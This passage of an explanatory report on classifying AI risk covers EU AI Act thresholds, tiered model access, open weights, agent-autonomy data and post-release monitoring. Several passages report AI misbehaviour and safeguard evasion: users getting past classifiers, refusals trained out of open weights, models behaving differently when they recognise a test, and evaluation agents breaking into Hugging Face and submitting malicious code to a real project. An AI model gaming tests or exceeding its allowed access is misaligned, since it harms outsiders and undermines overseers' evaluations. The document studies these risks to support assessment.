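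A provider can estimate training compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. It must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Adding filters does not reduce training compute, so the presumption of systemic risk still applies, although a provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

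Once a model exists, testing it is a better way to assess its capabilities than relying on the computing power used to train it, because better training methods let smaller models do what only larger ones could do before. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document covering the company's legal duties, states that its Preparedness Framework does not depend on legal compute thresholds. The same model can therefore be in one class under the company's scheme and another under the law.

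### One model under two kinds of access

Anthropic's 2026 releases show that access can differ widely between models of the same ability. In April it limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to secure important software through Project Glasswing. Less than three months later it released a model of the same class to the public. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the company had earlier considered no existing safeguards sufficient for a public release.

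According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two products launched on 9 June are the same underlying model.

| | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Users** | A small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers | The general public |
| **Safeguards** | Lifted in some areas | A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers requests on some topics. |
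| **Scores on hacking tests** | Far ahead of Opus 4.8 | Similar to Opus 4.8 |

The scores come from Anthropic's own evaluations. Fable 5 does no better than Opus 4.8 on the hacking tasks because its classifiers detect them and pass them to Opus 4.8. An assessor who tested only the public product would get a reassuring result that was accurate for most customers but would understate the risk from anyone who got past the classifiers. Anthropic describes getting past them as extremely difficult but not impossible.

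The safety of Mythos 5 depends more on the choice of users. Neither arrangement is safer in every case, as an invented example shows. If Fable 5 has 10 million users, 1,000 of them mean harm, and 1% of those get past the safeguards, then ten attackers have the model's full ability. If Mythos 5 has 5,000 vetted users and one of them means harm, only one attacker has that model's full ability, despite the weaker filters. But if Anthropic extends Mythos 5 to 100,000 users with the same proportion of attackers, the number rises to 20, so the residual risk increases without any change to the model or its filters.

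Anthropic planned to widen access through a broader programme for trusted users. In September, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) again presented one model with two levels of safeguards.

The published thresholds would not have been enough to predict these decisions. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, but the table of thresholds in version 3.4 of its policy has no entry for cyberattacks, while OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies both include one. An assessor who wants to know who can use a model, and for what, should read the company's release documents as well as its policy.

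### Judging the two biology thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make and use a known type of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. A model reaches the higher threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the few specialists in the world who could develop a new type of weapon.

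In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The higher threshold is particularly hard to test. Anthropic puts the number of relevant specialists in the hundreds, so an experiment comparing them with a model would have few possible participants. A realistic test would also involve developing the weapon, so developers have to rely on tests of separate skills and on expert judgement about whether a model with those skills would meet the threshold.

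The lower threshold is easier to study, because novices are easy to find and can practise on harmless material. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025 and the other had only the internet. The tasks modelled the steps of working with a virus.

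Four of 77 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 of 76 without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences were not significant either. The researchers' pooled estimate was that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

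The trial is good evidence against a very large effect on completing the core tasks. If AI had raised the completion rate from 6.6% to 30%, a trial of this size would have detected it about 97% of the time. It is much weaker evidence against a smaller effect that could still matter. If AI had doubled the rate to 13.2%, the trial would have missed the difference about 75% of the time.

The trial also cannot show how a later model should be classified. Opus 5.5 came out more than a year after the mid-2025 models in the trial, so Anthropic could be right to treat it as over the lower threshold even if they were below it. Users may have become better at asking for help since then. Because the trial tested novices, it has little bearing on the higher threshold, which concerns teams that already know how to work in a laboratory.

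The result should still make an assessor cautious about written tests. A model may answer questions about laboratory work very well, but the person using those answers may still make mistakes in the lab. A developer that relies on written tests may therefore put a model in too high a class, and it needs practical trials to find out. Those trials take months, and the developer may be selling a different model by the time they finish. Until the results are available, treating a model as over the threshold is a sensible precaution if the harm could be catastrophic.

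### What open weights change

A model's weights are its learned parameters. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model without going through its developer. Some developers publish the weights, which lets researchers study the model and lets companies use it without sending their data to anyone else.

Once a model's weights are published, the developer also can no longer ensure that the model runs with the safeguards its class calls for. Classifiers on the developer's servers and bans on abusive accounts have no effect on a copy running elsewhere. Refusals trained into the model remain in the published weights, but others can remove them with further training. Google DeepMind warns that releasing weights may allow people to remove any safeguard, whether trained into the model or deployed alongside it.

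For an open model, residual risk from deliberate misuse is close to inherent risk. If the company behind the photo editor published the model's weights, an assessor should expect a determined user to succeed in about 40% of attempts, the rate with the filters off, instead of 0.4%.

Inherent risk can also rise after release, because others may train the model on specialised data or connect it to better tools, so a score from release day is a minimum. Google DeepMind tries to account for this by testing models with the kinds of tools and extra computing power that later users are likely to add. But it cannot test modifications nobody has thought of yet, and a developer cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded.

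The law only partly covers these changes. The EU AI Act's exemptions for open-source models do not extend to models with systemic risk. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third as many calculations as the original training. For the model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴. If removing its refusals took 10²⁰ calculations (an invented figure), the person who did it would be far below the threshold and would not have to carry out a new assessment as its provider.

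Publishing a model's weights can still be defensible. Google DeepMind allows it if the benefits outweigh the risks, and doing so adds little danger if equally capable models can already be downloaded. Stolen weights create the same risk without the benefits, which is why all three companies' schemes include security against theft.

### Is one click of approval a safeguard?

Feng and colleagues base their autonomy scale on the user's role, but they object to treating a lower level of autonomy as safer. They argue that an agent that needs one click of approval may be as dangerous as one that needs none.

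They are largely right about deliberate misuse. In the earlier example of the coding agent, a careful developer who read every proposal stopped 18 of 20 harmful actions. An attacker would approve all 20 because the attacker wants them carried out. The approval step therefore protects people from the agent's mistakes but not from a user who intends harm.

Requiring human approval can slow an attacker down if the agent asks for it often enough. Suppose an attack takes 200 actions and each approval takes 15 seconds. In an eight-hour day, one person can approve about nine attacks if the agent asks before every action, but 1,920 if it asks once per attack. An attacker who can write a short program to click "approve", or who has the model's weights, can remove this limit.

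Capability thresholds that mention human involvement need careful reading. One of OpenAI's tests for Critical hacking ability is whether the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without human intervention". A provider could add a confirmation button and claim that its model no longer meets this test, even though the model's ability would be unchanged.

An assessor can test whether human approval contributes to an agent's ability by replacing the human with a program that always approves. If the agent succeeds just as often, the approval should not lower the agent's risk class. If the agent succeeds only when an expert corrects its plan, a lower class may be right, because many attackers lack that skill.

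### What worst-case classes cost everyone else

The argument against classifying models by their worst use is that almost nobody uses them that way. Anthropic reports that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and acknowledges that they sometimes catch harmless requests. OpenAI warns that Astra's safety checks may interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks and tasks that seem unrelated to cybersecurity.

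If attackers are rare, most of the people stopped by even a good filter will be harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a million sessions a day, of which 100 are malicious. The safeguards interrupt 95 of the malicious sessions and 39,905 harmless ones. If each interruption costs the user $2 of time, the daily cost is about $80,000, or $840 for every malicious session stopped. That is cheap if such a session might lead to a regional blackout, but expensive if the likely result is a defaced website. The companies reserve these thresholds for very severe harm, which avoids imposing this burden for every kind of misuse.

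How much a safeguard disrupts users also depends on its type. When a request to Fable 5 triggers the filter, a weaker model answers instead. When Astra's monitor for unauthorised behaviour intervenes, a ChatGPT user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through OpenAI's API stops.

A model's worst-case classification also need not apply to every product that uses it. Under the AI Act, the model's provider bears the duties for systemic risk. Using such a model to answer questions about delivery times does not make a florist's website a high-risk system, and the florist does not have to test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to attack a power station.

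The objection is strongest for people who defend computer systems, because looking for a flaw to repair involves much the same work as looking for one to exploit. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the limits will block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix vulnerabilities. Programmes for trusted users reduce this problem for those they admit. A bank with a security department can apply to one fairly easily, but a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software the bank depends on may not know the programme exists.

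## Checking the score against live operation

An assessor can assign all the scores described so far before any customer has used the system. After release, the assessor can check them against usage records, complaints and recalls. For AI agents, the most detailed public evidence of this kind comes from Anthropic, which can observe how people use its own models.

### How much freedom users give an agent

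Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is traffic from thousands of customers on the company's public API, which other businesses use to build products on Claude. Anthropic can't reliably link separate API requests into one session, so it studied single tool calls, such as running a piece of code or sending a message. The second source is Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. The company can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but they cover only one product, which people use overwhelmingly for software work.

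Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic and had Claude score each one from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and a 10 means the action could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit human instructions, and a high score means it is operating independently. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

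| Group of actions | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden ways to steal access keys into ordinary-looking software | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who ask | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Sending reminders scores more than twice as high for autonomy as retrieving medical records but less than half as high for risk. This is another sign that autonomy is a poor predictor of risk.

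Most of the calls were low-risk. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The Claude Code data show how supervision changes with practice. At the time, the product asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users. (A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.)

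Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, but have switched from checking each action beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though not every interruption is a check on the agent's work. Users interrupted to supply missing context or corrections in 32% of cases, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and because they already had enough help to go on alone in 7%.

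Most sessions also contain no interruption. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns, according to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026). If the turns were independent, a 9% interruption rate per turn would leave about 69% of such sessions uninterrupted (0.91⁴). Interruption counts can't distinguish users who were watching an agent that made no mistakes from users who weren't watching.

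Human involvement was also lower on more complex tasks. On the API, 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% for highly complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds.

### How far the figures can be trusted

Claude did the scoring, and Anthropic's researchers could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules. They checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person who wasn't there, so the 73% is an upper limit. Anthropic treats the risk and autonomy scores as a way to compare actions. If Claude were too lenient about everything, the ranking in the table would still hold, but the finding that most actions are low-risk might be wrong.

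Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in the traffic were security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades took place. It also can't see what its customers do after a call, so an agent that looks independent may have a human reviewing its work later.

The 0.8% is the share of actions that are irreversible, not the share of sessions that contain one. If an agent made 50 tool calls per session and irreversible actions were scattered at random, about a third of sessions would contain at least one (1 − 0.992⁵⁰ = 0.33). If those actions were concentrated in a few customers' products, far fewer sessions would contain one, but those customers would face much more risk than average. The sampling also gives more weight to agents that work in many small steps, so an agent that edits 200 files counts 200 times as much as one that sends a single contract.

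Outside researchers have checked part of this. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. That is close to Anthropic's figure for new users. But the agent asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns, whereas Anthropic had found that it asked more often than people interrupted it. The developers in SWE-chat are early adopters working on public projects, so neither sample is enough to establish the pattern for other users.

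Baumann and colleagues also counted corrections that users made after the agent had finished a turn. Users made these corrections after about 46% of prompts. Counting only interruptions therefore misses most user corrections.

### One design score, a spread of live levels

Suppose the provider of the coding agent from the earlier examples scores it before release, assuming that a developer approves every action. The agent would score 1 on INSYTE for independence from intervention, but with automatic approval it would score 3. In live operation, some sessions would therefore score 1 and others 3. The example uses Anthropic's shares of sessions with automatic approval, rounded to 20% for new users and 40% for experienced ones, but the session numbers are invented.

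| Month | Sessions by new users | Sessions by experienced users | Sessions at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90,000 | 10,000 | 22,000 (22%) |
| Twelfth | 30,000 | 70,000 | 34,000 (34%) |
| Thirteenth, after a sales campaign | 130,000 | 70,000 | 54,000 (27%) |

Between the first month and the twelfth, the share of sessions at level 3 rises by half because users have become more experienced, although the provider has not changed the code or the default settings. The sales campaign then brings in beginners, who mostly approve each action, so the share falls. But the number of sessions that run without step-by-step approval rises by 20,000. An assessor who tracks only the percentage would report that the agent is being used more cautiously, even though it is probably taking more unapproved actions than in any earlier month.

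Averaging the live levels makes things worse because no session runs at the mean, which is 1.44 in the first month and 1.68 in the twelfth. It is better to report the design score with the share and number of sessions at each live level.

A real product has more than two settings. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) gives Claude Code a range of autonomy levels, from L1 to L4, because its planning mode is close to an ordinary chatbot, while automatic approval lets it take many steps alone. The same person may also use different settings on the same day. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study of software practitioners, found that how closely they supervised agents varied with the task's risk and complexity, trust, and time pressure.

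Even at one setting, the agent does more for some people than for others. In Anthropic's follow-up study of about 400,000 sessions, a typical prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about twelve. An "expert" here is someone who knows the subject of the task, even if they are new to the agent. An accountant using Claude Code for the first time can therefore start a longer run of unsupervised work than a programmer with hundreds of sessions who is trying an unfamiliar language.

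The provider can also change the starting point for many users at once by changing the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions in June 2026 started with all permission prompts bypassed. From 14 August, the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, a classifier checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. The 20% and 40% figures from February therefore apply to a product with a different default, and the design score of 1 would no longer fit the new one.

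More autonomy did not necessarily mean more risk in this case. Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task in which it had replaced one permission request with a dangerous command. The testers caught the command 13.6% of the time, close to the rate for the inattentive developer in the earlier example, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose, so developers at work may do better.

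Anthropic's data from real sessions show the same pattern. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in the new mode. These data are harder to interpret because users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing more delicate work.

### Why tests before release miss rare misuse

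Suppose that one session in 10,000 involves a particular misuse, and that test sessions are a fair sample of real ones. The chance of seeing no case in *n* sessions is:

P(none) = (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

| Sessions | Expected cases | Chance of seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | Practically zero |

A provider that makes 1,000 test runs will usually see no cases, but a million live sessions will produce about 100. This can happen even if the testers did nothing wrong, because the test was too small, as with the 300 attempts on the photo editor's filters.

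Someone still has to find the 100 cases, and when misuse is rare, most of a monitor's alarms will be false, as with the filters on powerful models. A provider without enough staff to review every alarm may learn little from a million sessions that it didn't already know from the tests.

Testers can find rare misuse much more easily if they know which situations prompt it. Suppose developers misuse the coding agent by telling it to switch off a security check, but only when the check is holding up a release. If that situation arises in one session in 1,000, and one developer in ten then gives the instruction, the misuse occurs in one session in 10,000. But if testers stage 1,000 held-up releases, with developers who behave as they would at work, they should see about 100 cases before the product goes on sale. Testers can't use this method for situations that nobody has thought of.

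More runs also don't help if the tests cover the wrong kind of work. Wang and colleagues matched 43 sets of agent tests to American jobs and found that the tests concentrate on computing and mathematics, which account for 7.6% of employment. Management made up only 1.4% of the test examples, although 88% of management work is digital. Live data currently have a similar bias, since software engineering accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. An assessor will therefore find little evidence, from before or after release, of how an agent behaves in a law office.

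Models may also behave differently when they recognise that they are in a test. The calculation above assumes that misbehaviour is as likely in a test session as in a real one. If a model misbehaved in 2% of the sessions it took to be real and in none that it took to be tests, a provider could run a million recognisable tests and see no misbehaviour. Making tests more realistic reduces the problem, and providers can check whether it has worked using records of real use. This check is imperfect because a model may also mistake a real task for a test.

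### Tests that reached outside systems

An AI system classed as "before release" rather than "in live operation" can still put people outside the laboratory at risk, as two evaluations in July 2026 showed. During a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an evaluation organisation, examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted.

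An evaluation that can reach other people's systems needs its own risk assessment, because the people at risk include outsiders who have never heard of the product. A provider that assesses risk only for the launch date will leave these outsiders out.

### Field testing

Between scripted tests and release, a provider can watch ordinary people use the system under partly controlled conditions. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, compare most AI evaluation to a clinical trial, which tests a drug in a controlled setting, and argue that AI also needs something like the monitoring that drugs receive after approval. They point out that people phrase requests, interpret answers and repurpose tools in unpredictable ways, and that standard tests treat this variety as noise. Field testing captures some of it. *Reality Check* (2025) describes field tests as running over several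 sessions, which gives people time to adapt to the technology and unusual situations a chance to arise.

NIST, the US standards institute, has tried this in its programme for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. The tasks were discussing a television series without giving away the plot, planning a meal and planning a trip. Each could go through three kinds of test:

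- **Model testing:** NIST puts a fixed set of questions to the application.
- **Red teaming:** People try to make the application break its rules.
- **Field testing:** People use the application for the task as they might in ordinary life.

NIST (2025) published example scores for three of the applications. They run up to 10, and a higher score means more risk that the application gives invalid or unreliable answers.

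| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: trip | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| B: television | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| C: meal | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

The rows cover different applications and tasks, so NIST warns against comparing them. Within a row, scores differ widely depending on the kind of test. Application A scored more than three times as high in ordinary use as on fixed questions, while application C scored less than half as high. An assessor therefore can't correct a laboratory score by adding a standard margin, because the score may be too high or too low.

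The fixed questions may explain application C's result. The meal planner had only eight, including a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better" and one for a guest with coeliac disease. People in the field test could plan whatever meal they liked, and many of their requests were probably easier.

Field testers can also miss problems in the answers they receive. Someone planning a day in Baltimore, for example, may not know that the suggested bus doesn't run on Sundays. For applications A and C, the testers' questionnaire answers gave risk scores of 1.67 and 2.03, while annotators who assessed the conversations afterwards gave 3.06 and 3.56. For application B, the testers gave the higher score. A provider that relies on complaints may miss the same kinds of problems, which can make a live product look better than it is.

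These figures illustrate a method and are not firm measurements. *Branching Out* (2025) cautions that the pilot's results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty and should not be used to rank models. The testers also followed instructions and knew they were in a study, so field testing can't replace live operation. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for this type of evaluation.

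### What happened to medical AI after clearance

Medical devices provide a longer record, because US manufacturers need the FDA's permission to sell them, and they report many of the problems that follow. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall records. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3%) a total of 182 times. Of those recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the proportion for all devices that reach the market by the same route. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement.

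*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled. The median time from approval to recall was 458 days. This looks slower than the earlier result from Lee and colleagues, but they counted every recall while Ren and colleagues counted devices, so a product with several early recalls weighs more in the Lee study.

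Both studies link recalls to weak evidence before release. In Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 7.8% of devices with no clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The two groups may differ in other ways, and the percentages are based on only 17 and 13 recalled devices, respectively.

Ren and colleagues also found that devices with reports of possible misuse were recalled more often. The FDA's "usage" problem code covers people not using a device as its manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of the 31 devices with such a report (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (3.6%). After adjusting for other factors, the researchers estimated that devices with a usage report were about 3.3 times as likely to be recalled at any given time, with a 95% interval from 0.97 to 10.71. The association is fairly clearly positive, but its size is uncertain. A device can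 also have a usage report and a recall for unrelated reasons, so the figures don't establish that misuse caused the recalls.

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reports a recall rate of 5.8% for AI devices, which is lower than the rate for devices without AI. A low rate could reflect safe products or poor reporting, because a recall happens only after somebody has noticed a fault and the company has acted on it. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* examined the FDA's database of adverse events and found much of the information missing, vague or misleading.

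Direct measurements of accuracy are more informative. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a 2025 analysis that pools earlier studies, compared software for finding bleeding in the brain in controlled studies and in real clinics. For commercial systems, the share of bleeds detected was 7.7 percentage points lower in clinics, a relative drop of 8.1%, which implies a fall from about 95% to 87%. Likely reasons include different patients, different scanner settings and poorer images from emergency departments.

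An average can also hide poor performance on one type of equipment. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* tested a breast-screening system on past scans, with the software making the decision alone. On Siemens and GE machines, the software found about as many cancers as the usual readings by two radiologists. It performed considerably worse on Philips machines, even after the researchers adjusted its threshold for each type of machine. A clinic with Philips machines should therefore give the system a worse score than a clinic with Siemens machines, even though both use the same software for the same purpose.

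*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes current monitoring of radiology AI as frequently manual and reactive, and often dependent on knowing the correct diagnosis. The correct diagnosis becomes harder to establish as the software works more autonomously. While a radiologist reads every scan, the hospital can count how often the radiologist and the software disagree. If the software starts reporting normal scans alone, the hospital loses that comparison for those scans unless it pays someone to keep reading a sample of them.

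### What live data cannot give

Live data show harm only after it has happened. That may be acceptable for badly edited photographs, because the provider can apologise and correct the fault. But if a capability could help kill thousands of people, the provider can't wait for the first case and has to decide using evidence from before release, even if that evidence is much weaker.

Harm that a safeguard has prevented is also hard to see. Suppose a provider adds a filter and successful misuse falls from 100 cases a month to 10. The filter may have stopped the other 90, or the people responsible may have moved to a competitor's product. To tell which, the provider needs to count blocked attempts too. If it recorded 90 a month, the filter is probably working, but if it recorded only 5, most of the missing misuse has gone elsewhere.

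Private uses may never enter the records. A provider can't see how people use copies of a model that they run on their own computers, and Baumann and colleagues could study only developers who had chosen to publish their sessions. Even where a provider holds the data, it may have promised not to look closely. Anthropic leaves out any group of actions that involves too few customers or too few calls. This protects people's privacy, but a misuse confined to three customers would not appear in the published results, however serious.

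Stricter monitoring would close some of this gap but reduce users' privacy. Reading every conversation would expose patients who ask about symptoms and employees who ask about their rights, nearly all of whom are doing nothing wrong. A provider can limit the intrusion by having software search for signs of serious misuse and letting staff read only what it flags, but the provider will then find mainly the kinds of misuse it already knows to search for.

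Intent is the hardest thing to recover from an agent's log. The highest-risk group of actions in Anthropic's table is hiding ways to steal access keys in ordinary-looking software. A criminal might do this to rob a company, but a security team might make the same tool calls to test whether its own reviewers would notice. Whether this is deliberate misuse or legitimate testing depends on who asked for it and whether the company agreed, which the log may not record.

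The same difficulty affects rules that depend on the deployer's purpose, such as the EU's ban on sexual images. If the photo editor's records contain one such image from a catalogue studio, the studio may have been trying to make it, or the editor may have produced it by mistake when asked to remove a coat. Fifty images of the same singer, each made after a slightly different prompt, would be much better evidence of purpose. But a provider that deletes its records after each session to protect its users would see only single images, and would have to ask the studio what it intended.

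## Deciding when a new classification is needed

A provider has to decide whether the old classification still holds when it finds misuse that its testers did not know about, such as fifty fake nude images of one singer in the photo editor's records. A customer that puts a product to a new use faces the same decision, and so does a provider that replaces the underlying model.

Reclassification means assigning a new class or score because the system, its use or the evidence has changed. Most changes don't require it. An assessor can check whether a change affects anything the old classification relied on, then repeat only the affected steps.

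| Trigger | Example | Who acts first | What to redo |
|---|---|---|---|
| New use | A customer ranks job applicants with an office assistant. | The deployer | Intended purpose and risk class |
| New users | A developer opens a restricted model to the public. | The provider | Foreseeable and deliberate misuse |
| More autonomy | A team turns on automatic approval for a coding agent. | Whoever changes the setting | Autonomy score, then likelihood of harm |
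| New tools | An assistant that drafted emails can now send them. | Whoever connects the tool | Autonomy score, misuse and severity |
| New model version | A provider replaces the language model in its product. | The provider | Capability tests, and any earlier test whose result may differ |
| New environment | A clinic runs screening software on another maker's scanners. | The deployer, with the provider's data | Performance tests under local conditions |
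| New evidence | Complaints show that a filter fails more often than the tests suggested. | Whoever holds the evidence, then the provider | The old score, using the new evidence |

Whoever makes a change often can't assess it alone. A team that turns on automatic approval knows how closely it watches the agent, but only the provider knows how the agent behaved unsupervised in tests. When the provider releases a new model version, it lacks the deployer's knowledge of how closely the agent is watched, and the deployer may not know that anything has changed.

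### Monitoring and incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep looking for such changes. They must actively and systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies.

Deployers supply part of that data. According to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, they must monitor the system as the provider's instructions describe and keep any logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system may present a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must stop using it and tell the authority and either the provider or the distributor.

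In its 2026 amendments, the European Union dropped a planned compulsory monitoring template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the high-risk duties begin for the uses listed in Annex III.

Article 73 deals with serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. They also include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so a hiring tool that unlawfully rejects older applicants can cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

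The provider must report an incident to the authority once it establishes that the system caused or probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The deadline is 10 days for a death and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must also investigate and correct the fault. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

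These duties apply only to systems that are already high-risk, so an incident does not move the system into a new class. It may show that the provider underestimated a risk, and the repair may change the system enough to require a new assessment. But the company that sells the office assistant as a tool for drafting and scheduling has no duty under either article to find out whether customers are using it to rank applicants.

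### Planned changes and substantial modifications

Before a provider sells a high-risk system, a conformity assessment must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose it was assessed for.

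An assessor needs to establish whether the provider planned for the change and, if not, whether it affects the system's compliance or purpose. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) confirms that changes the provider determined in advance and documented are not substantial modifications.

In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) applies the test to a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department later uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it, but four smaller changes are harder to judge.

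| Change | Why it might be substantial | Why it might not be |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies. | The provider assessed it for entry-level jobs. | It still ranks outside applicants. |
| The retailer retrains it on the past year's applications. | Accuracy may shift between groups of people. | The data are of the same kind as before. |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off. | Different people reach the shortlist. | The vendor supplied the controls for doing this. |
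| The vendor replaces the underlying model. | Accuracy changes significantly. | The first assessment may have covered upgrades. |

The plan needs limits on what retraining may change, because an assessor couldn't check the result against a plan that said only "we will retrain every year." Suppose the provider's plan allows yearly retraining as long as the shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women stay within 2 percentage points of each other. Before retraining, the tool shortlists 31% of the men and 30% of the women. Afterwards it shortlists 32% and 26%. Although the provider planned the retraining, it can't rely on the plan because the 6-point gap exceeds the limit.

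Schnurr points out that providers can choose strategically how broad to make their first assessment, because a broader one means fewer later changes will need a new assessment. But a broader assessment should also require more evidence. For example, a provider that wants its assessment to cover every job from cashier to accountant needs evidence that the tool ranks accountants properly.

When a modified product needs a new assessment, the manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not change, according to the European Commission's general guide to product rules, which Schnurr uses to interpret the Act.

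### The office assistant after sale

Suppose the company sold its office assistant with the narrow description from the earlier example, which covers drafting, meeting summaries, interview scheduling and polishing finished appraisals, and clearly excludes every high-risk use. In January 2028, a customer's personnel department starts using it to rank job applicants, although the contract forbids this.

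Under the amended rule in *Article 25* on the AI Act Service Desk, the Commission's help site, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system not classified as high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk, counts as its provider. So does anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, or who substantially modifies one that remains high-risk afterwards.

The customer's duties therefore depend on how the company sold the assistant. If the company advertised it for every task in every department, then on the Commission's reading, the intended purpose included ranking from the start, and the customer has not changed that purpose.

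| Duty | Sold for every task | Sold for narrow tasks, if the customer has changed the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, technical documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring | Software company | Customer |
| Human oversight, keeping logs and telling applicants about the system | Customer | Customer |
| Explaining the system's role to a rejected applicant who asks | Customer | Customer |
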